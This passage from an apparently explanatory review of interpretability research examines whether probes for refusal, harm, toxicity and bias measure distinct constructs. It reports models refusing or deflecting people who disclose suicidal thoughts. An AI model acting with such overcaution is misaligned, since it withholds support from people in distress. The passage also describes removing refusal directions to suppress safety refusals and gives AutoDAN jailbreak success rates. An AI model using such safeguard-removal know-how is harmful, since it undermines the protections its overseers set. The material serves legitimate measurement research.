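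Adding either direction with strength α increases the component along g by α/√2, so the refusal rate rises by the same amount either way. But the first probe's score also depends on the component along s₁, and the second's on the component along s₂. If these two components vary independently across texts with a variance of 4, and the component along g has a variance of 1, the scores correlate at only 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A team would therefore conclude from the scores that the probes are distinct measures, even though steering with either direction has the same effect on refusal.

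Removing a direction can distinguish the two kinds of refusal. If a text of the first kind has activation 4g + 4s₁, removing r₁ takes away the whole activation. If a text of the second kind has activation 4g + 4s₂, removing r₁ leaves 2 along g, which may still be enough for a refusal. (All these numbers are illustrative.) Researchers can therefore test whether kinds of refusal differ by removing each direction in turn and checking which refusals remain. Gemma's 96% and 25% are half of such a test. The other half would need a direction whose removal stops mainly the non-safety refusals.

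### Several directions for one kind of refusal

Even directions at right angles can share an effect in this way. If g = (r₁ + r₂) / √2, both r₁ and r₂ raise the component along g, and so does any sum of them with positive weights. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports whole regions of this sort, called concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

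where the b's are directions at right angles and at least one λ is positive. An optimizer searched for directions that caused refusals when added, stopped them when removed, and changed replies to harmless requests as little as possible when removed. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, particularly in smaller models.

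As the example shows, a model with a single refusal component could produce the results for addition. Removing one of two orthogonal directions can also weaken the other in later layers, so the researchers set a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four worked better than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no similar improvement.

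These results are good evidence against the claim by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they do not show that the directions represent different kinds of refusal. The optimizer used the same harmful prompts and target replies for every direction, so the directions may be different parts of the mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

### Political refusals

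*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines political censorship as refusals that a model makes because a topic is politically sensitive. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared a political direction with a safety direction in five models. The political direction came from 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen Square, and 24 matched controls. The safety direction came from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

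In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was between −0.14 and 0.06 at every reported depth. In GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 in early layers, suggesting a shared mechanism, but fell to 0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30) with a broader set of political prompts. Yi's cosine also fell, from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

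The low cosine similarities are still weak evidence about refusal, because both directions contrast types of prompt rather than refused prompts with answered ones. Yi never refused the political questions in English, so its political direction is very unlikely to represent refusal of those questions.

Removing the directions tests refusal more directly. Qwen3-8B still refused 35% of political questions after Frank removed the safety direction, but none after he removed the political one. However, removing the political direction also left 92% of the replies wrong, empty or garbled (calculated here), and the model sometimes substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Some refusals may have vanished because the model no longer recognised the subject. The other models tested gave more accurate answers after the removal, but they had refused at most about 10% of the questions before it.

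Political refusal may also depend on more than recognising a forbidden type of content. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that three models refused 127 of 618 political items that they had labelled "non-mobilizing". A refusal probe can also miss political control in models that answer instead of refusing. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while the later Qwen3.5 models refused none, and a judge model placed their answers at the propaganda end of a five-point scale.

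### Refusals to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Models sometimes refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, although these people are usually seeking support. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse these messages through the same activation direction as harmful requests. The paper built the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still separated the disclosures a model refused from those it engaged with. AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

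Goel and colleagues then removed the direction and regenerated replies to sets of disclosures that had drawn many refusals. In Llama, the combined rate of all forms of refusal fell from 30–39% to under 1% in each of three datasets, while removing a random direction made little difference. Llama seems to use one mechanism to refuse in these two very different situations.

In Phi, by contrast, removing the generic direction almost eliminated explicit refusals, but replies that deflected the person or failed to engage did not become rarer. On posts from a Reddit support forum, they made up 15.6% of replies before the removal and 18.1% after it (calculated here). Phi's generic direction therefore controls outright refusal but not these softer forms, and a probe trained on explicit refusals could miss them.

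A lower refusal score on these conversations is not evidence that the replies have improved. A judge model checked each reply for problems such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama, it refused less often, but the share of its replies to the Reddit posts with at least one problem rose from 48% to 72%. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems. When the researchers restored the refusal component in Phi under those instructions, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a problem, compared with 44.7% without the instructions.

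## Are toxicity and the kinds of harm separate, or one general dimension?

Probes for hate speech, fraud, threats and privacy violations may each detect a different kind of harm, or they may all detect one general dimension of harm. Psychologists have debated a similar question about intelligence for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which Spearman attributed to a single general factor. Probes for different kinds of harm could also correlate because of a general factor.

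### How to look for a general factor

Suppose a team runs k probes on the same texts and correlates their scores. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix add up to k, and the largest one divided by k is the share of the variance that lies along the best single dimension. If every pair of probes has the same correlation r, that share is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If six probes all correlate 0.5 with one another, the first dimension accounts for 58% of their variance and each of the other five accounts for 8%. To decide how many dimensions to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only those with eigenvalues larger than the ones from random data of the same size.

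Researchers then compare factor models. A one-factor model attributes all the correlations to one common factor. A several-factor model has a factor for each kind of harm and lets these factors correlate. A bifactor model has both a general factor G and a specific factor S for each kind, all uncorrelated:

x = λ_G G + λ_S S + e

For example, if every probe has a loading of 0.7 on G and 0.5 on the S for its kind of harm, two hate speech probes correlate 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, while a hate speech probe and a fraud probe correlate 0.49. The difference of 0.25 is the evidence that hate speech is more than general harm. Researchers with only one probe per kind, as in most published studies of harm probes, can't calculate this difference because they can't separate S from the error e.

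Even a very large first factor does not prove a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection against Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are 100 independent causes, such as violent words, mentions of money or an imperative tone, and each probe responds equally to a random half of them. Any two probes then share about 25 of their 50 causes, so they correlate at about 0.5. Six such probes give the same 58% as before, although no single cause produces the correlations.

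### When the general factor is model size

Language model benchmarks show why a general factor needs careful interpretation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. When Kearns fitted five factors, one explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had called a factor like this "artificial general ability". But the number of parameters in each model accounted for 47% of the variation in Kearns's factor, so much of this apparent ability may reflect model size.

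Size is only part of the explanation, though. When Kearns subtracted the performance that size predicted, the average correlation fell only to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Kearns also fitted a model that put the scores on a logistic scale and let size influence the factors. Its two largest factors explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory. However, with the logistic scale alone, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. The change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

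Safety scores averaged over models invite the same mistake if newer models are both larger and more thoroughly trained for safety.

Size is constant within one model, so it can't explain correlations across texts. But a mixture of plainly harmful and plainly harmless texts can have a similar effect. If each pair of six probes correlated at 0.80 only because of such a mixture, like the two probes in the earlier example, the first dimension would explain 83% of the variance (calculated here).

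### Fifty-five kinds of harm

The strongest published case for a single dimension comes from directions instead of scores. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each kind, they contrasted ten questions from the CategoricalHarmfulQA dataset (CatQA) with ten Alpaca instructions. They then put the 55 directions into a matrix and calculated its effective rank, the smallest m for which

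(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

The σs are the matrix's singular values. The square of each one is the amount of the directions' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes. With τ at 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. For directions that are equally long and equally similar to each other, an effective rank of 1 would require cosines of about 0.95 (calculated here).

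The 55 probes therefore measured almost the same thing, but it is less clear that they measured harm. CatQA includes barely harmful kinds, such as tax planning, so the common axis may partly separate CatQA's questions from Alpaca's instructions. Shah and colleagues also scored individual words in 300 texts from RealToxicityPrompts. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". The small differences between directions did not follow CatQA's broader categories either. The agreement between those categories and the clusters of directions averaged 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

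Even when the effective rank is low, the activations may contain more than one dimension of harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. The average AUROC barely fell, from 0.97 to 0.96. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a mean of 0.78 for refitted probes in one setup across 12 models, and concludes that the harm signal is concentrated. Some of the signal still remained outside the main direction.

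Shah and colleagues then steered Llama away from harm along the main axis. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the share of safe replies rose from 89% to as much as 100%, while the model's general knowledge declined slightly. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a method that evolves jailbreak prompts, from 94% to 50%. AutoDAN always succeeded against Qwen2-7B, with or without steering.

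These results show that one direction can affect many harmful replies, but a direction that causes refusal would do the same. To support a general harm factor, the researchers would need to show that steering reduced every kind of harm by a similar amount, but they report only totals. They note that removing the main axis had the same effect as removing all 55 directions, since both raised the share of safe replies from 89% to 91%. But that is a change of only two replies in 100, so this test could hardly have detected a difference between the two.

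### How much comes from the harmless texts?

All 55 probes used Alpaca instructions as their harmless examples, and a shared baseline can make unrelated directions look alike. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in OLMo-2 1B for six moral categories (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), matching each moral sentence with its own neutral sentence of similar topic, length and structure. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six concepts with no obvious connection to one another (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), first with matched neutral sentences and then with one shared set of them.

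| Directions | Baseline | Average cosine | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched | 0.01 | 18% |
| Six moral categories | Matched | 0.26 | 39% |
| Six non-moral concepts | Shared | 0.53 | 61% |

Tense and sentiment appeared to share a stronger general factor with a shared baseline than care and fairness did with matched baselines. The moral categories do seem to have something in common, since their 0.26 is far above the 0.01 for non-moral concepts built in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this could be emotional charge rather than morality, because the study didn't test emotional but non-moral sentences for comparison.

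The last column adds no independent evidence. Substituting the average cosine for r in the formula for equal correlations reproduces all three first-component shares to within one percentage point. When a paper reports both a high average cosine and a large first component, the two results therefore count as one piece of evidence.

Reblitz-Richardson also rebuilt the six moral directions in OLMo-2 7B from an independent set of short moral scenarios. Directions for the same category from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different categories within the original dataset, built by the same difference-of-means method, had an average cosine of 0.41. The care and loyalty directions from one dataset were therefore typically more alike than the care directions from the two datasets, which fails the third Campbell-Fiske criterion. The independent set had only five scenarios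 per category, so noise explains some of the failure, but the separate moral categories have little convergent validity so far.

### Harm directions during training

In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace followed seven kinds of harm through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They computed a direction for each kind by subtracting the average activation on Alpaca instructions from the average on 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. The directions did not merge into one. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group. Privacy violations remained the furthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between.

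That pattern looks like a general factor with some specific structure, but part of it was present before training, when the model had random weights and could not have learned anything about harm. Even then, the directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts almost perfectly. Maruyama and Pace attribute this to words that are common in one dataset and rare in the other. After they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum, so the rewriting had not removed every superficial cue.

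The moral directions, which had matched baselines, behaved differently. Their average cosine similarity was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 within 5,000 steps and then declined slowly to 0.29. We would expect this difference if the Alpaca baseline produced much of the early similarity between the harm directions, although the two studies also used different models and methods.

Fine-tuning the base model to follow instructions also moved the directions for hate speech and privacy somewhat closer to the direction for general harm.

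Applying each category's probe to every other category, such as the fraud probe to hate speech, would be a more direct test than comparing cosines. Maruyama and Pace instead tested all seven directions on the same collections of general harmful prompts. Some directions scored well at early checkpoints there too, and the results looked most sensible when the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones. Good transfer between categories would therefore be evidence of a general harm dimension only if the harmless texts matched the harmful ones in topic and phrasing, because otherwise both probes could succeed by recognising the harmless texts from Alpaca.

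### What remains after removing general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, come closest to a bifactor analysis, although they split directions instead of scores. They computed a direction for each of CatQA's 11 broad categories from 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and a general harm direction from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the component along the general direction from each category's direction, leaving a residual. If the residual represented only the subject matter, such as computers or money, adding it to an ordinary request should not make the request seem harmful.

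To test this, the researchers reused Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence changed the most answers from "No" to "Certainly" in all three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Several others, such as physical harm and privacy, had smaller effects, and the rest had little or none. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

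The effects on refusal were less consistent across models (0.59 to 0.80) and did not always match the judgments of harm. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. If both categories affected the model only through one general harm dimension, the residual that raised the judgment of harm more should also have caused more refusals.

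Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness beyond the subject matter. Another possible explanation is that the residuals represent only the subject matter, and the model computes harmfulness from it in later layers. For example, the pair for adult content contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so its residual may mainly represent explicit sex. If adding that residual makes the model represent a recipe request as sexually explicit, the model could reasonably classify the request as harmful. The researchers' third experiment fits this explanation. When they added a residual at one layer, the activation's similarity to general harm usually rose in later layers, and by more than it did with random directions, even though the residual had no component along general harm at the layer where they added it.

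The general dimension may be partly a result of the specific ones. Early layers might detect slurs, weapons or nudity separately, and later layers might combine them into one representation of harm. A bifactor model cannot represent this, because it treats the general and specific factors as unrelated causes of the scores. If harm is combined this way, the layer a team chooses would also affect whether its probes appear to measure one construct or several.

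### Four kinds of toxicity

Toxicity raises the same question on a smaller scale. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained probes for insults, obscenity, threats and identity hate in GPT-2 Large, along with a fifth for toxic comments that had none of these labels. The average cosine between the five directions was 0.36, and the projections of several onto the model's vocabulary gave the same few swear words. To make the directions more distinct, Cho and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

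total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

where the sum covers every pair of probes. The cosines for the four named kinds were:

| Pair | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Insult and obscenity | 0.756 | 0.705 |
| Insult and identity hate | 0.438 | 0.306 |
| Identity hate and threat | 0.341 | 0.151 |
| Obscenity and identity hate | 0.324 | 0.211 |
| Insult and threat | 0.251 | 0.020 |
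| Obscenity and threat | 0.181 | 0.010 |

Only insult and obscenity were very similar before the penalty, and it hardly separated them. Overlapping labels probably explain much of that similarity, because a comment in this dataset can have several labels and people who insult others often swear.

Such a penalty can lower the cosine between two probes while barely changing what they respond to, so a lower cosine after training is not evidence that the probes measure distinct constructs. As an illustration, suppose two probes both have the direction (1, 0), and the penalty changes them to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0. If the first number in the activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the new probes' scores still correlate at 0.98, because the probes differ only in their weight on the second number, which barely varies.

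A better test would be whether separating the directions helps the probes distinguish comments that are insulting but not obscene from comments that are obscene but not insulting. Cho and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which was 76% without the penalty and 75% with it. The penalty also made almost no difference when they subtracted the directions to make the model's text less toxic. The toxicity score was 0.140 with or without it, compared with 0.415 for the original model.

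Their steering results are more informative. Subtracting a single general toxicity direction lowered the score for obscenity prompts from 0.455 to 0.236, and choosing among the five directions lowered it to 0.213. The gap was larger for threats (0.313 with the single direction, 0.148 with the five) and identity hate (0.315 and 0.139). The training data contained 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats, so the "toxicity" probe had probably learned mostly to detect swearing. It was a poor measure of threats, whether or not toxicity is one construct.

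The named categories don't fully account for the improvement either. Removing the fifth probe, which covers unlabelled toxicity, raised the overall score from 0.140 to 0.274, worse than the 0.224 from using a single direction. Cho and colleagues suggest that there may be other kinds of toxicity that the human labels miss.

### Toxicity and harmfulness

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, tried to test whether several directions control toxicity in a model that refuses requests, as several seem to control refusal. They computed a difference-of-means direction from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. When they removed it, the model no longer refused outright but still did not write toxic text. Removing another direction, based on the difference between two models' activations, made the output unintelligible. They abandoned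 the attempt because they had no working direction to start from.

The failure is relevant to discriminant validity because a direction built from toxicity labels changed how the model refused but left the toxicity of its text largely unchanged. Naming the direction after its training labels would therefore misdescribe its effect. However, Yu and colleagues describe the failure only briefly, without figures, and it does not show that no toxicity direction exists. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, which may be why the toxicity directions in DAPI worked as their names suggest.

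Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors concern a third property, the character that the model itself displays, with traits that include evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026) builds vectors for these three traits. Its prompts for evil tell the model to focus on "harming people and causing suffering", so an evil score should overlap with harmfulness. The model's character can still differ from the harmfulness of the request, as when a user asks a kind assistant for a bomb recipe or a malicious one about cakes. The prompts for all three traits also share a neutral opening, "You are a helpful assistant", although the instructions that follow it differ. Some similarity between evil and sycophancy vectors could therefore mean only that both depart from the usual assistant.

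Direct comparisons of toxicity probes with harmfulness or refusal probes are very rare in the research of 2025 and 2026. None of the studies above scores the same texts with both kinds of probe. One obstacle is that researchers usually train them on different parts of a conversation. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, averages activations over the model's reply and takes its labels from an automatic toxicity classifier, while most harmfulness probes are trained on the user's request with the dataset's labels. A low correlation between two such probes would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the difference in text rather than a difference between toxicity and harmfulness. If a user politely asks how to poison a reservoir and the model politely declines, the harmfulness probe should give a high score and the toxicity probe a low one, but a second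 harmfulness probe applied only to the reply might also give a low score.

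## Do measures of different biases measure different things?

People call a language model biased if it assumes that a nurse is a woman, if it insults immigrants, if it leans towards one political party, or if it grades an essay higher because other readers praised it. These faults share a name and perhaps little else, so "bias" is an obvious candidate for the jingle fallacy. The common tests ask very different questions:

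| Meaning of bias | Test | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes about groups | BBQ | When a story doesn't say which of two people did something, does the model pick the one who fits the stereotype or answer "unknown"? |
| Stereotypes about groups | CrowS-Pairs | Does the model favour "Women are always too sensitive about things" over the same sentence about men? |
| Stereotypes about groups | StereoSet | Does the model find a stereotyped continuation likelier than one that contradicts the stereotype? |
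| Hostile statements about groups | ToxiGen | Is a statement about a minority group toxic? |
| Unequal decisions | Simulated loan or court cases | Does the decision change with the person's gender or race? |
| Political slant | Opinion questionnaires | Does the model side with one party or ideology? |
| Errors as a judge | CoBBLEr | Does the model's choice between two options depend on which comes first? |
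| Errors in estimation | Malberg30k | Does an irrelevant number change the model's estimate? |

Researchers also classify biases differently. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors of models used as judges from "cognitive biases", which are systematic departures from a correct answer. But one of its four families of cognitive bias uses CoBBLEr, where the error is a preference that depends on the order of the options, and others would call that a judge's error.

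The other three families are errors in estimation, social stereotypes (tested with BBQ) and a tendency to choose the first answer in a survey. The models' ranking differed between families. Qwen2.5-72B was the most sensitive to the order of two options, which changed 66% of its choices, but its estimates shifted the least. Three models are too few to show whether the families are separate tendencies.

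Huang and colleagues then trained a probe for each family to distinguish prompts that recommended the bias from prompts that warned against it. For social bias, the prompts described demographic information as either a useful or an unreliable cue. The probes were 94% to 99.8% accurate. In an earlier version, only one of the two prompts contained advice, and the researchers concluded that the probes had just detected whether advice was present. Putting advice in both prompts is an improvement, but a probe can still succeed by detecting which advice the prompt gives, whether or not the model's answer is biased.

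Steering produced no evidence that the families of bias are separate. Subtracting a direction lowered the bias score by an average of 0.14 in its own family and 0.13 in the others (p = 0.61). Huang and colleagues suggest that the directions capture something common to many biases. However, subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions reduced it by only 1.6% more. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction used.

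### Neurons for seven social biases

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared seven kinds of stereotype using one method. They looked for individual neurons, which are single units in the model's feed-forward layers, that contribute to stereotyped answers. They turned CrowS-Pairs sentences into prompts with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and measured the gap between the probabilities of the more stereotyped answer ("Women") and the less stereotyped one ("Men"). They then estimated how much of the gap each neuron produced as its activation rose in m steps from zero to its normal value w:

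contribution = (w / m) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ)

where gₖ is the slope of the gap with respect to the neuron's activation at step k. For each kind of stereotype, they kept the 500 neurons with the highest totals.

Across three models, any two of these lists shared between 11.4% and 80.8% of their neurons. Two random lists of 500 in Llama-3.1-8B would share about 0.1% (calculated here from the model's roughly 459,000 such neurons). Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompt format. Every prompt asks for one word to fill a blank, and the answer usually names a group of people, so neurons that help produce such words could appear on every list. Most of Llama's bias neurons were in its last two layers, close to the output, which fits this explanation.

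Lists for different languages shared only 6.6% to 30.6% of their neurons. Lists for different stereotypes generally overlapped more than that, which is poor evidence of discriminant validity if languages count as methods. But the language lists pooled the stereotypes, and the stereotype lists pooled the languages. A proper test would compare the list for gender in English with the lists for gender in Chinese and religion in English.

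Gamboa and colleagues conclude that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias, because their neurons overlap most with the others. The average overlap of each list with the other six was:

| Stereotypes about | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25.5% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
| Disability | 14.2% | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| Gender | 34.5% | 44.4% | 36.5% |
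| Nationality | 38.2% | 39.7% | 60.1% |
| Religion | 22.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| Social class | 38.8% | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| Sexuality | 28.5% | 37.3% | 59.9% |

Class and nationality, whose overlap averages 46% over the three models, are better candidates for a bias that underlies the others than gender, which averages 38% (calculated here) and comes last in Gemma. In Olmo, religion comes first. However, a high overlap doesn't show that one bias underlies the others, because a list based on few or inconsistent sentences contains more noise, which lowers its overlap with every other list.

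To check the neurons on a second dataset, the researchers silenced them and measured the change in BBQ's bias score, which for ambiguous questions is

s = (1 − u) × (2p − 1)

where u is the share of "unknown" answers, which are the correct ones, and p is the stereotyped share of the remaining answers. The score fell by 22% in Gemma, 26% in Olmo and 85% in Llama, so neurons found with CrowS-Pairs also affect BBQ. This is some evidence of convergent validity. But Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, from 53% to 43%. A model that guessed at random would have a p of about 0.5 and a bias score near zero, so damage to the model may explain part of Llama's improvement. Olmo lost only 1.5 points of accuracy, which makes its result more convincing.

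### Gender and race directions

A direction can represent gender without representing bias about gender. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) asked eight models which gender a sentence described, and built a direction from the activations, weighted by how strongly each model favoured "female" or "male". On new sentences, projections onto this direction correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 with the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. They call the typical size of that difference a bias score. However, they removed explicit gender words from only half of the sentences, so a model that correctly identified a woman from the word "she" would also get a high bias score.

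The direction partly transferred to a task in which the model chose a pronoun for a person in a sentence, such as a surgeon. In Qwen-1.8B, projections onto the direction correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female over male pronouns. But the neutral point was misplaced, as most projections fell on the female side of zero, including those for many sentences where the model preferred a male pronoun. Subtracting the average activation on a sample of the new sentences corrected this.

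For race, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, provide a better test of convergent validity. They built one direction from sentences in African American and mainstream white English, and another from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race. The two directions had cosines of 0.58 to 0.84. The researchers then measured racial bias in simulated criminal convictions in four ways. They changed the defendant's dialect, stated the defendant's race, or steered along either direction. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points:

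| Model | Dialect in the text | Race stated in the text | Dialect direction | Identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The effects of the two directions always have the same sign, and they are close in size except in Saul-7B, a legal model where the directions came from different layers. But stating the defendant's race in the text had the opposite effect in every model, so a team that measured "racial bias" this way would report the opposite of a team that used steering. Perhaps an explicit mention of race triggers caution that the models learned in safety training.

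### Seven cues that mislead a judge

The best evidence that types of bias differ inside a model comes from models used as judges. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had models grade answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues that left the content unchanged. The seven types of cue were the name of the source model, length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims about revision, and the author's social identity. For six types, human raters compared the answers and found no meaningful difference in quality, which supports calling the changes in grade a bias.

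The cues had very different effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the grade by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07. A note that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered the grade, by 0.46, so favourable cues did not simply reverse the effects of unfavourable ones.

To measure how a cue changed activations, Xu and colleagues subtracted the activation for the plain answer from the activation for the same answer with the cue. They used only answers whose grade changed by at least two points. At layer 25, one direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in these differences within each type of bias, and five directions accounted for 83% to 89%. The researchers therefore estimate that each type occupies three to five directions, so a linear probe, which measures only one, would miss much of this variation.

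They then swapped the directions. If all the types were one bias, the direction for citations should lower grades as much as the direction for reviewers' opinions. The table gives the average change in grades for the three types where every figure comes from the same kind of direction:

| Type of cue | Its own direction | Directions for other types | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
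| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claims about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The direction for one type of bias had 39% to 45% as much effect on another type as that type's own direction did (calculated here), well above the effect of random directions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the types share some directions but also have their own. The evidence that each type has its own directions is good, but it comes from one model. The shared directions are harder to interpret because the researchers selected answers that received lower grades. Any representation of "this answer deserves a low grade" would therefore contribute to every direction, even if the biases had nothing else in common.

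A probe can also detect a cue without measuring its effect. Classifiers trained on the activations were better at recognising answers with unfavourable cues (AUROC 0.97) than at predicting which of the judge's grades would fall (AUROC 0.84).

### When a refusal counts as fairness

BBQ's formula gives a model a lower bias score when it chooses a person less often. Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 90% of the questions and gives the stereotyped answer to all the rest. Its score is 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.10. A second model answers "unknown" to 20% and gives the stereotyped answer to 60% of the rest and the opposite answer to 40%, so its score is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16. The first model appears less biased, although it follows the stereotype every time it picks someone. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions, so the low score is fair as a measure of behavior, but it doesn't show that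 the model has no stereotyped associations. Huang and colleagues found almost no stereotyping on BBQ but many refusals.

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) studied biases that a model's refusals may hide. They asked models to choose which of ten groups best fits a description, such as which nationality is most likely to produce a strong job candidate. In Llama-2-7B, activations for these questions were more similar to the refusal direction than activations for BBQ or StereoSet questions. Bias tests therefore differ in how much refusal affects them.

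When the researchers reduced refusals, the models showed strong preferences. Qwen-14B's rate of valid answers rose from 13% to 94%, and its answers disproportionately associated Muslims with terrorism. Llama-3.1-8B chose Americans as strong job candidates about 91% of the time (calculated here from the published deviation), compared with 10% under equal treatment. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, because a model that always picks an option it only slightly favours looks as extreme as one with a strong prejudice.

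Llama's BBQ scores hardly changed when refusals were reduced. The score for race went from −1.15 to −0.48, and the score for appearance from 15.51 to 15.13. Himelstein and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing refusals did not create the biases. But the rate of "cannot determine" answers to ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so there was little reason to expect the scores to change.

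Refusals can also distort comparisons between groups. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 refused, on 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The researchers scored all the responses with seven bias instruments. The table shows how many times more bias each instrument measured for North Koreans than for Americans. It leaves out three that flagged nearly everything or nothing.

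| Instrument | Refusals left out | Refusals included | Refusals flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 1.6% |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 14.3% |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | 1.6% |

HurtLex flagged every refusal only because its list contains "can", which its tokenizer extracts from "can't". Without that entry, its ratio with refusals included was 0.77. The other three instruments scored most refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that Llama refused more often appear better treated. The first column also shows that four instruments meant to measure bias gave ratios from 0.79 to 4.96 on the same answers, which is weak convergent validity even allowing for the wide uncertainty in a small study.

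If an instrument passes every refusal, the ratio it reports is

reported ratio = (b₁ / b₂) × (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂)

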